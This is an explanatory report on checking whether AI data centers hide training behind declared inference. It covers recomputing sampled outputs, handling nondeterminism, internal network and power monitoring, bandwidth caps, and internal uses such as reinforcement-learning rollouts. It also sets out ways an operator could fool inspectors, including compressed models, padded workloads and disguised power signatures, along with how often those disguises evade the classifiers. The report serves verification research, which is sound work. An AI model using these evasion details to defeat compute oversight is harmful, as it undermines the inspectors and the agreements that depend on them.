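Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. The inspector can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the number of tokens, but utilisation is much harder to determine. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

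DeepSeek's published day of traffic shows how much this matters. The arithmetic needed only 15% of the capacity of its 227 nodes, so that was its utilisation if the stated figures are right. An inspector who assumed a different figure would get a very different result:

| Assumed utilisation | Nodes explained by the same traffic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 340 |
| 15% | 227 |
| 20% | 170 |

At 20%, 57 nodes would look suspicious even though DeepSeek had hidden nothing. At 10%, an operator with 340 nodes could serve the same customers on 227 and use the other 113 for training. Baker and colleagues prefer to assume efficient operation, so that a cheating operator can't free up chips by being more efficient than the inspector expected. To protect honest operators, they suggest assuming a level achievable in practice and helping less efficient operators reach it, possibly with payment.

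An operator could also exaggerate the work itself. Baker and colleagues consider three ways of doing this:

- **Repeated work.** The operator claims to have done the same calculation many times when it did it once. The inspector can look for duplicates and require reasonable use of a cache.
- **Padded software.** The declared program contains calculations that serve no purpose, and the operator skips them. Inspectors would have to examine the code, which the researchers consider the hardest of the three problems.
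- **Predictable answers.** The operator finds a cheaper way to get the output than running the model. The inspector can require the model's intermediate results to match as well.

Sealed records would make the accounting more reliable. The facility could see how much text the requests repeated, so an operator could no longer conceal how much computation its cache could save. The facility could also check reasoning that the service never sent to customers. If a recomputed request produced 12,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, the inspector could count all 12,300 tokens.

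Some versions of compute accounting estimate the total from electricity use instead of chip-hours. They still need recomputation, because a power meter can't confirm that the declared work took place, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out.

### Why an honest answer may not repeat

A chip rounds numbers as it calculates, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a calculator that keeps four digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. In a busy service, the order of additions changes constantly because it can depend on how many other requests are in the batch. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ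 too.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same input 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different outputs, even though it always generated the most likely token, with no deliberate randomness.

Their own method tolerates small differences. Most services add random numbers to the scores of the possible next tokens and choose the token with the highest total. If the operator records the seed that generated the random numbers, the inspector can reproduce them. The inspector then runs the operator's whole answer through the model in one pass and checks each token. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again.

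Suppose the inspector computes totals of 7.31 for "large" and 7.30 for "big", and the operator's answer contains "big". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the total for "big" were only 4.10, rounding would be an unlikely explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million output tokens for each setup. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly when the operator ran the declared model. With false alarms held to 1%, the method needed only 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly when the operator had used a compressed version that stored each weight in four bits instead of 16. Detecting this is useful because a compressed model needs less hardware to run, which could free chips for training. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

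A second method compares compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values, and it needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit version. A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but a different model could have generated it.

The token method couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the largest model's randomness setting when honest results came from a mix of older and newer Nvidia chips. With matching chips and software, it could detect the increase within a few thousand tokens. Inspectors would therefore do best to use the same chips and software as the operator.

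A false-alarm rate of 1% is also too high for the 3,200-record test. If 0.1% of the records were false, the sample would contain about three of them along with about 32 false alarms, and the inspector could not tell them apart. Catching false records this rare requires answers that repeat exactly. But if 10% of the records came from a compressed model, there would be about 350 alarms, far more than rounding could explain. Only cheating on this scale would free many chips, so a tolerant check may be good enough to find hidden training.

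### Making answers repeat exactly

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact repetition and think fairly simple methods can remove all of them. Operators can record the random seeds, rerun whole batches instead of single requests, and use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't matter. Hardware errors are so rare that the inspector can repeat a calculation that goes badly wrong.

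The main question has been how much this slows the service. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab released software whose results did not depend on batch size. It gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model, with a throughput overhead of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The team behind SGLang, a program for serving models, then cut the overhead to about 34%. An operator that had to use it for every request would still need at least a third more chips to serve the same customers.

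Using the slower software only for some requests doesn't necessarily help. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed its entire batch, cutting throughput by 56%. It proposes checking only the requests that need repeatable answers and redoing them where necessary. That suits customers who ask for repeatable answers, but an inspector who samples afterwards needs every answer to be repeatable.

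Later systems avoid much of the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) found that most ordinary software gives a token the same result anywhere in a batch, provided the batch keeps the same shape. It therefore pads batches to fixed shapes and uses special software for only a few operations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports fully repeatable calculations, from training through inference, with "minimal performance overhead". If other companies can match this, speed will no longer be a strong objection.

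Software that promises repeatable answers does not always provide them. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the SGLang and vLLM modes meant to give repeatable answers by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. With a small Llama model, three of the four setups matched in every comparison. With a small Gemma model, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. One test is especially relevant to inspectors because it compares scores from writing an answer token by token with scores from reading the finished answer all at once. In that test on Gemma, the best setup matched in 192 of 384 comparisons and the worst matched in three.

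A mismatch in the raw scores doesn't always change the chosen token, so these setups could still suit a tolerant check. Qin and colleagues also built a system, Vosti, that passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, but more slowly than the ordinary modes of either program.

### What the gateway does to timing tests

The gateway's fixed schedule interferes with some tests that use response times. In one of Cankaya and colleagues' examples, the gateway holds packets in windows of 10 milliseconds. That would hardly affect measurements of a one- or two-second wait for the first token, or of a 100-second gap between a customer's questions. But the gaps between tokens may be only 20 milliseconds, so an outside observer would partly measure the gateway's schedule instead of the chips' speed.

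A stricter version sends a fixed number of packets per connection in every window. A carrier would then see a steady stream on each open connection, even while the model was idle. This would hide when tokens arrive and make the carrier's byte counts a poor guide to the number of tokens. Inspectors would have to get that number from the sealed records instead.

An agreement could preserve the timing evidence by having the gateway record each packet's arrival time before changing the schedule, and include these times in the sealed record. The secure facility could then run the timing tests and report only the results.

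### Customers' privacy and operators' secrets

Hashes protect the conversations that nobody checks, but those selected for checking must still enter the secure facility, along with the operator's model and software. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides guard. It could take in large amounts of data but release only a very short result, such as "pass" or "fail". If repeating a computation exactly requires rerunning the whole batch, the facility will also receive other customers' requests from that batch.

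Storing records creates a risk even if the facility is secure. Some AI companies promise not to keep certain customers' data, and a medical company or government department may insist on this. Baker and colleagues suggest letting customers store their own records, or keeping the records for only a few days. The inspector could also choose hashes without seeing the text, and the operator would then keep only the matching records. However, an operator that learned the choices while still serving requests might adjust its behaviour.

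They also consider exempting small customers from the checks. This would protect many private individuals. But those customers might not notice if the operator used a smaller model than it claimed, and that would undermine the compute accounting.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates the collection of evidence from its evaluation, so the evidence can be checked with tests invented later. Deleting the records after a few days protects customers but prevents such later checks.

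Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data behind it, could make a shared facility unnecessary. They are still slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. Checking 3,200 single passes would take about 30 days with one prover, or one day with 30. Sampling therefore makes the method less impractical than the figure for a full answer suggests, but today's largest models would take longer.

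Another approach is to recompute only part of a model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides a model into blocks of layers and gives the customer hashes of the values that pass between them. The customer can later choose which blocks to check. An inspector could use the same method to reduce the work in each check.

### Cost and readiness

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to monitor the site's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data center. Devices on the much faster links between the chips would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%.

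Storage costs more than the gateway devices. For 100,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of outgoing traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes, or 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is under 1% of the data center's cost. The estimate assumes that the operator stores a 200-byte message for every token without compression, so the real cost could be far lower.

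Much of the necessary equipment already exists. Stock exchanges use similar devices to record trades with precise times, and engineers have built machines that clean up packets at 100 gigabits per second. But Cankaya and colleagues had not tested their complete design in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while the 100,000-chip cluster in their storage estimate would need about 320,000 Mbit/s. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers several months.

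The open-source prototype *Fides* (2026) is a software testbed for a gateway that hashes packets. Its documentation reports that the hardware firm Amodo Design assessed 17 engineering tasks needed for this kind of verification. Four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track.

Part of the shortage is of people and money. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people from companies, universities and research groups mostly agreed on what a first working system should include. Demonstrations were still at an early stage, and a community of researchers in China working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent". Each government would need its own experts to examine the gateway before relying on it.

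## Checking the traffic against internal network use and power

An inspector can recompute every answer in the gateway's records and still miss chips that exchange data only with one another. But those chips use electricity, and if they are training a large model, they also send a lot of data over the site's internal network. When a cluster serves customers, its power use and internal traffic should both depend on incoming requests. If either is much higher than those requests require, part of the cluster may be doing something else.

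This comparison could catch partial cover, which the volume test catches only if the inspector has an accurate figure for the tokens each chip produces. However, the comparison requires the operator to accept meters inside the site.

### What training chips send one another

Groups of chips that train a model together average their gradients at every step. If the first group calculates that a certain weight should rise by 0.04 and the second that it should rise by 0.02, they exchange these numbers and both raise the weight by 0.03. Groups that answer customers' requests have no gradients to average, so each can work alone.

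Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare training and inference traffic for DeepSeek's R1. At two bytes per weight, a gradient for its 671 billion weights takes up about 1.34 trillion bytes. If a group of chips training the model sends and receives that much every ten seconds, its links carry about 270 billion bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving R1 to customers might write 720,000 tokens per second, or 1.4 million bytes per second at two bytes per token. Training therefore moves nearly 200,000 times as much data. Even if packaging increased each token to 200 bytes, the ratio would still be more than 1,800.

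With a gap this large, the inspector doesn't need an exact token count. An error of 10% in the volume test can hide 10,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000. But if those chips exchanged gradients in the usual way, the traffic between groups would stand out even with a tenfold error in the inspector's estimate of the customers' share.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a smaller model divided into experts, then used other models to generate text, pictures and five-second videos.

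| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 GB/s on average in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in other runs |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Picture inference | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Video inference | Bursts further apart than for pictures, and less traffic |

Training sent 1 GB/s over the internal network, 100,000 times as much as text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an alarm at 1 MB/s. Image generation came close to that level with only one request every two seconds, so an honest but busier image service could set off the alarm. Video generation was less likely to set it off because each video took so much computing that the chips rarely had anything to send.

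An inspector could avoid some false alarms by subtracting the customers' data from the internal traffic. If 700 kB/s of pictures leave through the gateway, the same 700 kB/s on an internal link needs no further explanation.

Loading a model onto the chips also broke the limit. The text model had 70 billion weights, or 140 GB at two bytes each, and would take about 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. An agreement would need an exception for loading. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or passing the weights through a server that the inspector trusts. Loading traffic also looks different from training traffic, because weights travel in one direction while gradients go both ways.

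The test was very small, with only four chips. Each model could run on one or two chips, so the servers had little reason to exchange data during inference. A large service may spread one copy of a model over many servers, and some services, including DeepSeek's, use separate servers for prefill and decode. In either case, intermediate results have to move between servers even when no training is taking place. The inspector would then have to measure network traffic into and out of each complete group of servers that work together to serve a model, rather than each server.

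The monitoring software also ran on the machines it was monitoring. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable", so a real inspector would need equipment that the operator can't alter.

### Training with less communication

Some training methods exchange data much less often, so that developers can connect chips over slow networks. In DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with an exchange every 500 steps, the total data sent between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, and the steady stream became occasional spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s.

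Those spikes were still far above the 1 MB/s alarm threshold. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and a second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, would catch exchanges that fell between readings.

But the total had fallen about a hundredfold, and better methods could reduce it further. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, reports that a recent distributed training run, Covenant-72B, compressed the exchanged data 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. A limit set just above what the service needs would therefore be safer than one set just below what today's training needs.

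Some kinds of training exchange less data than others. Fine-tuning can be limited to a small fraction of a model's weights, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether network limits would stop either.

### Capping the connections

An agreement could also restrict the traffic, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, instead of only measuring it. Lucid Computing's version would divide a cluster into groups just large enough to serve the permitted models, such as racks of 72 chips. It would limit each group's outside connection to 1 gigabit per second (125 million bytes per second) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing thinks this is at least twice what the most demanding legitimate mix of text and pictures would need. Routers would send each customer's request to a group at random, and the groups could not contact one another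 directly. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, software outside the group would do it.

The main obstacle for an operator trying to train a model is memory. Training a model takes about six to ten times as much memory as running it. For a model ten times the size of today's largest, the operator would have to spread one copy over roughly 36 to 71 groups, which would need to exchange intermediate results constantly. The cap would slow these exchanges, and random routing would send most of the results to the wrong group. With 100 groups behind a router, a result would reach the intended group 1% of the time.

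Lucid Computing estimates that the restrictions would increase the chip-hours needed for such a training run by a factor of at least 350, from 69 million to about 24 billion. Even with 720,000 chips, it would take nearly four years to finish.

These numbers are uncertain. Lucid Computing is a company describing its own design, which it had not yet built or asked anyone to attack. The 350-fold estimate comes from an appendix written by an AI model. The appendix makes many assumptions in the trainer's favour, but it also lists the largest public low-communication runs at about 10 billion weights, and Covenant-72B is larger. The penalty is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 gigabits would reduce it to 35-fold.

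The estimate also applies only to a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times Lucid Computing's guess for today's largest. The penalty would be lower for smaller models, and the design isn't meant to stop training that fits inside one group. Training a model the size of today's largest on the same amount of text should take about a tenth of the 69 million chip-hours, or about 11 years on a single group of 72 chips. Smaller models and fine-tuning would take much less time.

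The operator also must not choose which groups sit behind which router. According to an estimate in the appendix, the penalty could fall to as little as 25 without that rule. If the routing really is random, it also prevents an operator from quietly reserving 4,000 of its 10,000 chips for training, because every group would keep receiving customers' requests and have to answer them. The proposal doesn't mention this advantage.

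### Recognising training from its power use

Power readings are harder to falsify than network records, because an inspector can clamp a meter around a cable without relying on the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings per second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

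Training was recognisable mainly because the chip updates the weights at the end of a step, which it does not do during inference. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip's power drops briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised the training in four ways, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three, and it caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four. Under the fourth, which mixed small weight updates into ordinary inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The results come from a single chip, and monitoring a whole cluster this way would take thousands of probes.

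Chips already have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy overall. Its accuracy was 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised jobs, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips together. This result is more relevant to large training runs, but the tests used no more than eight chips per server.

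The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute samples that contained no training. At that rate, an honest cluster of 10,000 chips would have about 300 wrongly flagged at any moment. A more basic problem is that the readings come from chips the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari say the method needs hardware that prevents anyone from altering the readings, a requirement the external probe avoids.

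A meter on the site's main supply would be simpler to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson and colleagues look for a rhythm in the site's total power. During training, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange data, about once a second. Their power falls by around 30% during each exchange, so the site's total rises and falls with them. An inference service has no common rhythm because its batches change constantly and its groups of chips work separately.

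The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. In the simulations, a test for one fixed frequency caught 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a method from submarine tracking that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It caught every run at that level of drift. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second.

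Disguising the rhythm was possible, but in a small training experiment the two most effective disguises made learning less efficient, so reaching the same result took 93% and 267% more computing.

This method can give false alarms too. Servers that do only prefill can develop a regular rhythm under steady load, and so can large batch jobs. A big enough battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the power draw that the meter records, and an honest operator might install one to protect the electricity grid. The inspector would then need a second meter on the chips' side of the battery. Most importantly, Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center and have not checked their model of inference power against measurements.

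### How much hidden work the energy allows

A power meter can also measure the total energy a chip uses, which limits how much hidden work it can have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates this limit for an A100 chip, starting from a simple sum:

total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The overhead is what the chip uses regardless of its work. If the inspector knew the first and last terms on the right, they could subtract them to find the hidden work. But the energy per operation varies with the chip's clock speed, the number format and even the numbers' values. Changing only the values altered the energy by a factor of almost two.

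Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, or about 131 trillion operations per second. Going by the study's measurements:

1. The declared work could draw anything from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts.
2. The overhead is uncertain by another 41 watts, so up to 184 watts of hidden work could pass as normal variation.
3. At the lowest energy cost measured for hidden work, 184 watts would pay for about 361 trillion operations per second.

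That is 1.16 times the chip's capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use simpler arithmetic, which runs faster. This is a worst case, and a real operator may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. In actual runs matched for total energy, the researchers hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

If the hidden work uses the number format usual for training, the worst case falls to 0.66. It falls to 0.23 if the inspector can also rerun the declared work and measure its energy use. That step works only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed during the original run, and no method for finding that speed is ready to use. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead, the worst case could be as low as 0.059.

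The study does not extend these results to a whole site. If they applied to a 10,000-chip cluster, a value of 0.23 would mean hidden work equal to 2,300 chips running at full speed. That would be a much looser check than a volume test with a 9% error.

### Power against requests

An inspector could plot the site's power against its request rate at different times of day and see whether power falls when requests do. This comparison would not require estimating the energy of each operation.

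In a simplified example, each of 10,000 chips draws 100 watts when idle and 600 watts when busy, whether it is training or serving customers. The operator claims that customers keep every chip busy in the afternoon. At night, the gateway receives 20% as many requests as in the afternoon.

| What the chips really do | Afternoon power | Night power |
|---|---|---|
| All serve customers as needed | 6.0 MW | 2.0 MW |
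| 6,000 serve customers as needed, 4,000 train all day | 6.0 MW | 3.6 MW |
| 6,000 serve customers as needed, all the rest train | 6.0 MW | 6.0 MW |

In the last row, chips that customers don't need at night also switch to training. An inspector couldn't detect this from an afternoon reading, but the night readings are very different. The inspector doesn't have to know how many tokens a chip can generate, so an operator gains nothing by exaggerating the work behind each request. An operator with 4,000 training chips would have to stop four-fifths of them every evening to match the expected 2.0 MW at night.

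In practice, power doesn't always rise with the number of requests. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports power measurements from an H100 system serving a small Llama model. Each major change in power coincided with a change in the number of requests in progress. Prefill used 80% to 90% of the chips' rated power, and decode used 40% to 60%. But as the number of requests grew, power eventually stopped rising. Losing some requests might therefore make little difference to the power use of a heavily loaded cluster.

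Wilkins and colleagues also simulated a site with 240 servers, using a day of requests from a Microsoft coding service. The site's power followed the same broad daily pattern as the requests, peaking in the afternoon and dropping towards idle overnight. It sometimes lagged because requests waited in a queue before reaching the chips. For a single server, the power model's typical energy error was below 5% for ordinary AI models but about 11% for two models divided into experts, a common design for the largest AI models.

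Other researchers have collected data that could help an inspector predict the normal relationship. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) includes recordings of chips serving between 0.25 and 8 requests per second, with steady and bursty arrivals. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) calculates a service's power from its requests, and finds that the time per token rises in a nearly straight line with the number of requests in progress. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues recorded the power use of H100 chips ten times a second during training, fine-tuning and inference, then used the results to model whole data centers.

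This work is for engineers who plan data centers and electricity supplies. Nobody appears to have published a test that uses a real site's power use and requests to look for hidden training, so the error rates of this method are unknown.

The agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied was honest, but it would probably have failed a simple version of this check. Its chips still drew 80% of their daytime power at night, although far fewer requests arrived. The cluster in the example above, which trains on 4,000 chips all day, drops to 60% at night. An inspector who looked only at these percentages would be more suspicious of the honest platform than of the cluster.

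Counting tokens instead of requests would help, because a few long jobs can keep many chips busy. The inspector should include input tokens and account for batch work that customers submitted earlier in the day. Meters on individual racks would also help, because they would preserve more of the detail that an inspector could match with particular requests. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, a single server's power varied much more, relative to its average, than the whole site's, because fluctuations in different servers' power partly cancelled out.

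A more active test would be to send all new requests to another site for ten minutes, at a moment the inspector chooses. Answers already in progress would finish, and power use should then fall close to its idle level. An operator training in secret would have to stop almost immediately to produce the same drop. Long-running agents and batch jobs could keep an honest operator's cluster busy for longer, so the operator would have to declare them beforehand.

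If the power stayed high, the inspector would know only that the chips were still computing. They might be training, or running inference for the operator itself, including rollouts for reinforcement learning.

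## Real inference that serves no outside user

Chips that keep computing when no customers are using the service may still be doing inference, as the operator claimed. Recomputation and workload classifiers test what computation the chips perform, but checks on customers are needed to establish whom the output serves. Suppose a laboratory uses 3,000 of its 10,000 chips to answer customers and the other 7,000 to write practice problems for its next model. All the chips are running a finished model, so even a perfect classifier would label all of the work inference, although 70% of it goes into building a new model.

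Whether this breaks an agreement depends on how the agreement defines training. The same uncertainty applies when a laboratory uses inference internally for reinforcement learning, tests of new models, or research by its own AI agents.

### How reinforcement learning uses inference

Pretraining uses text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe a repeating loop:

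1. Software picks a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The current model makes several attempts at each task. Each attempt is a rollout, which may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning and, for an agent, calls to outside tools.
3. A checker scores each rollout, for instance by comparing its final answer with the correct one.
4. The training software changes the weights to make the better attempts more likely.
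5. It copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again.

One common method compares each score with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, so the update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the answers the chips generated.

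The weights don't change in the second step, so a chip generating rollouts is doing inference by any technical definition. This step usually takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts used 70% of computing resources with a 16,000-token limit.

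Other measurements are lower. In *TAILROLL* (2026), rollouts took 62% of a training step (1,946 of 3,135 seconds), also with a limit of 16,000 tokens. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% when the answers resembled those of an ordinary service and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. The share also depends on the size of the model, the number of attempts per task and the cost of scoring them.

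Rollouts account for a much smaller share of the arithmetic than of the time. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, so if every generated token goes through one update, rollouts account for only about a quarter of the operations. They take so long because generating tokens one at a time leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Most of a reinforcement learning run could therefore count as inference under an agreement that measures chip-hours, but as training under one that measures operations.

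### Looking for rollouts

If the whole loop runs at one site, almost nothing has to cross the gateway, because the tasks come from stored files and the answers and new weights stay inside. The volume test and a power meter would show that the chips were busier than customers' requests required, but not what the chips were doing.

Splitting the loop between two sites would make it more visible to an inspector. Suppose one cluster generates rollouts for a model with 32 billion weights and another updates the model. At two bytes per weight, the first cluster receives 64 billion bytes after every update. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives a batch of about 8,000 rollouts as typical for a model of this size. If each rollout contained 16,000 tokens of plain text, the cluster would send back about 0.5 billion bytes, so it would receive 125 times as much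 data as it sent. By comparison, DeepSeek's service processed only 3.6 input tokens for each token it generated. An operator could send less data per update, but the inspector would still see regular exchanges with a single other site.

The timing of power use inside the site may also help distinguish rollouts from customers' requests, which don't all start at the same moment. The simplest systems start a whole batch of rollouts together and can't update the weights until the last one finishes. *EfficientRollout* describes a test with a small Llama model in which half the rollouts finished within about 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish stood idle for about 76% of the rollout period. Power use at such a site should therefore fall towards the end of each batch and recover when the next begins. Newer systems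 overlap the stages, which would smooth out this pattern.

Changes in the weights would provide better evidence. A company that sells access to a named model can keep the same weights for weeks, but reinforcement learning changes them at every step. *SortedRL* cites 15 to 20 minutes as a typical time to generate one step's rollouts for a leading 32-billion-weight reasoning model, so a run could produce up to 96 versions a day. An inspector who recomputed samples with one declared version should find more mismatches as the weights moved further from it, although the first few changes might be too small to notice. The inspector would need records from inside the cluster, because these rollouts don't pass through the gateway.

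### Training data, tests and the laboratory's own agents

The other internal uses of inference don't change any weights while they run. They leave different traces:

| Use | Traffic at the gateway | Volume, timing and customers | Under an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Almost none if the weights change on site | Unexplained busy chips, often working in batches, with no customers | Forbidden if the limit covers reinforcement learning |
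| Synthetic training data | None, or large transfers of text | May match the claimed volume, but has no need for quick replies and goes to the operator | Allowed by a limit on training runs, perhaps not by a limit on AI development |
| Model evaluation | Almost none, apart from any outside tools | Unexplained busy chips, mostly when a new model is ready, with no customers | Probably allowed, and perhaps required |
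| Staff's research and coding agents | Requests from offices, or almost none if the agents run on site | Resembles a business customer, but the users work for the operator | Allowed unless the limit covers AI research |

Synthetic training data is text that one model generates to train another. At 1,000 tokens per chip per second, 10,000 chips would generate a trillion tokens in about 28 hours. If the operator sent this text to another site as the chips produced it, egress would average 320 Mbit/s, the same as if customers had received it as plain text. The cluster would therefore pass the volume test. It would also pass recomputation, because the declared model did generate the text. Distinguishing this traffic from customer traffic would require checking who received it.

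Even that check fails when a real customer wants the answers to train a model, as in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that MiniMax alone took over 13 million exchanges. An operator can also score its answers to ordinary customers and train on them later. In both cases, the same computation serves a customer and contributes to training.

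Model evaluation is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning because both begin with a model attempting tasks and a checker scoring the attempts. The attempts become part of training only if the answers or their scores are used to update the weights, which could happen several weeks later on different chips.

Evaluations can also use a lot of computing for good reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that modest limits on computing understated what models could do in cybersecurity tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* says that raising the limits changes the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent pace of progress. An agreement meant to make AI safer should not penalise a developer for testing its models thoroughly.

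An inspector can check whether the claimed amount of internal inference is plausible. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, the model attempts each one 20 times, and each attempt uses a million tokens. That is 10 billion tokens, or about 2,800 chip-hours at 1,000 tokens per chip per second. To keep 4,000 chips busy for 30 days, an operator would have to run more than 1,000 such evaluations. The operator should be able to show the results and explain why it needed that many evaluations.

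Traffic from a laboratory's own agents can look like traffic from an ordinary business customer. If staff send requests from their offices, the traffic follows the working day, with long runs of automated requests between human inputs. These users are real and want the output, but they aren't independent of the operator. If the agents are helping to develop the next model, some proposed limits would cover that work, even though the chips running the agents never update a model's weights.

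The effect of these agents may be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside research group's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. He argues that the true share is below 50%, because Anthropic also had more computing for experiments. One model he uses is:

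software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (R&D computing)⁰·⁴⁵

Labour includes work by AI agents. In this model, if agents doubled the laboratory's research labour, progress would speed up by about 46% without any extra computing for experiments. The exact figure depends on the exponents, but a training limit that ignored internal agents could leave a major source of progress unrestricted.

### How AI companies divide their computing

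Honest AI companies use a lot of computing for themselves. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates there that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If the split was still even then, the equivalent of some 870,000 chips was being used for R&D rather than to serve customers. Anthropic used most of its 2025 computing budget for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

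Only a small part of R&D spending goes on the final training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024. For slightly different periods, they estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, not of operations, and Denain and Wu warn that experiments often use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

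None of these estimates separates internal inference from the rest of R&D. Financial accounts may not help either. The market-research company Sacra puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but this figure covers both work for customers and the company's own work.

If an operator spread OpenAI's 2025 mix evenly across its sites, customers would need only 5,000 of every 10,000 chips. The volume test would then find a large gap at every site whether or not the operator was honest, so the gap would not be evidence of cheating.

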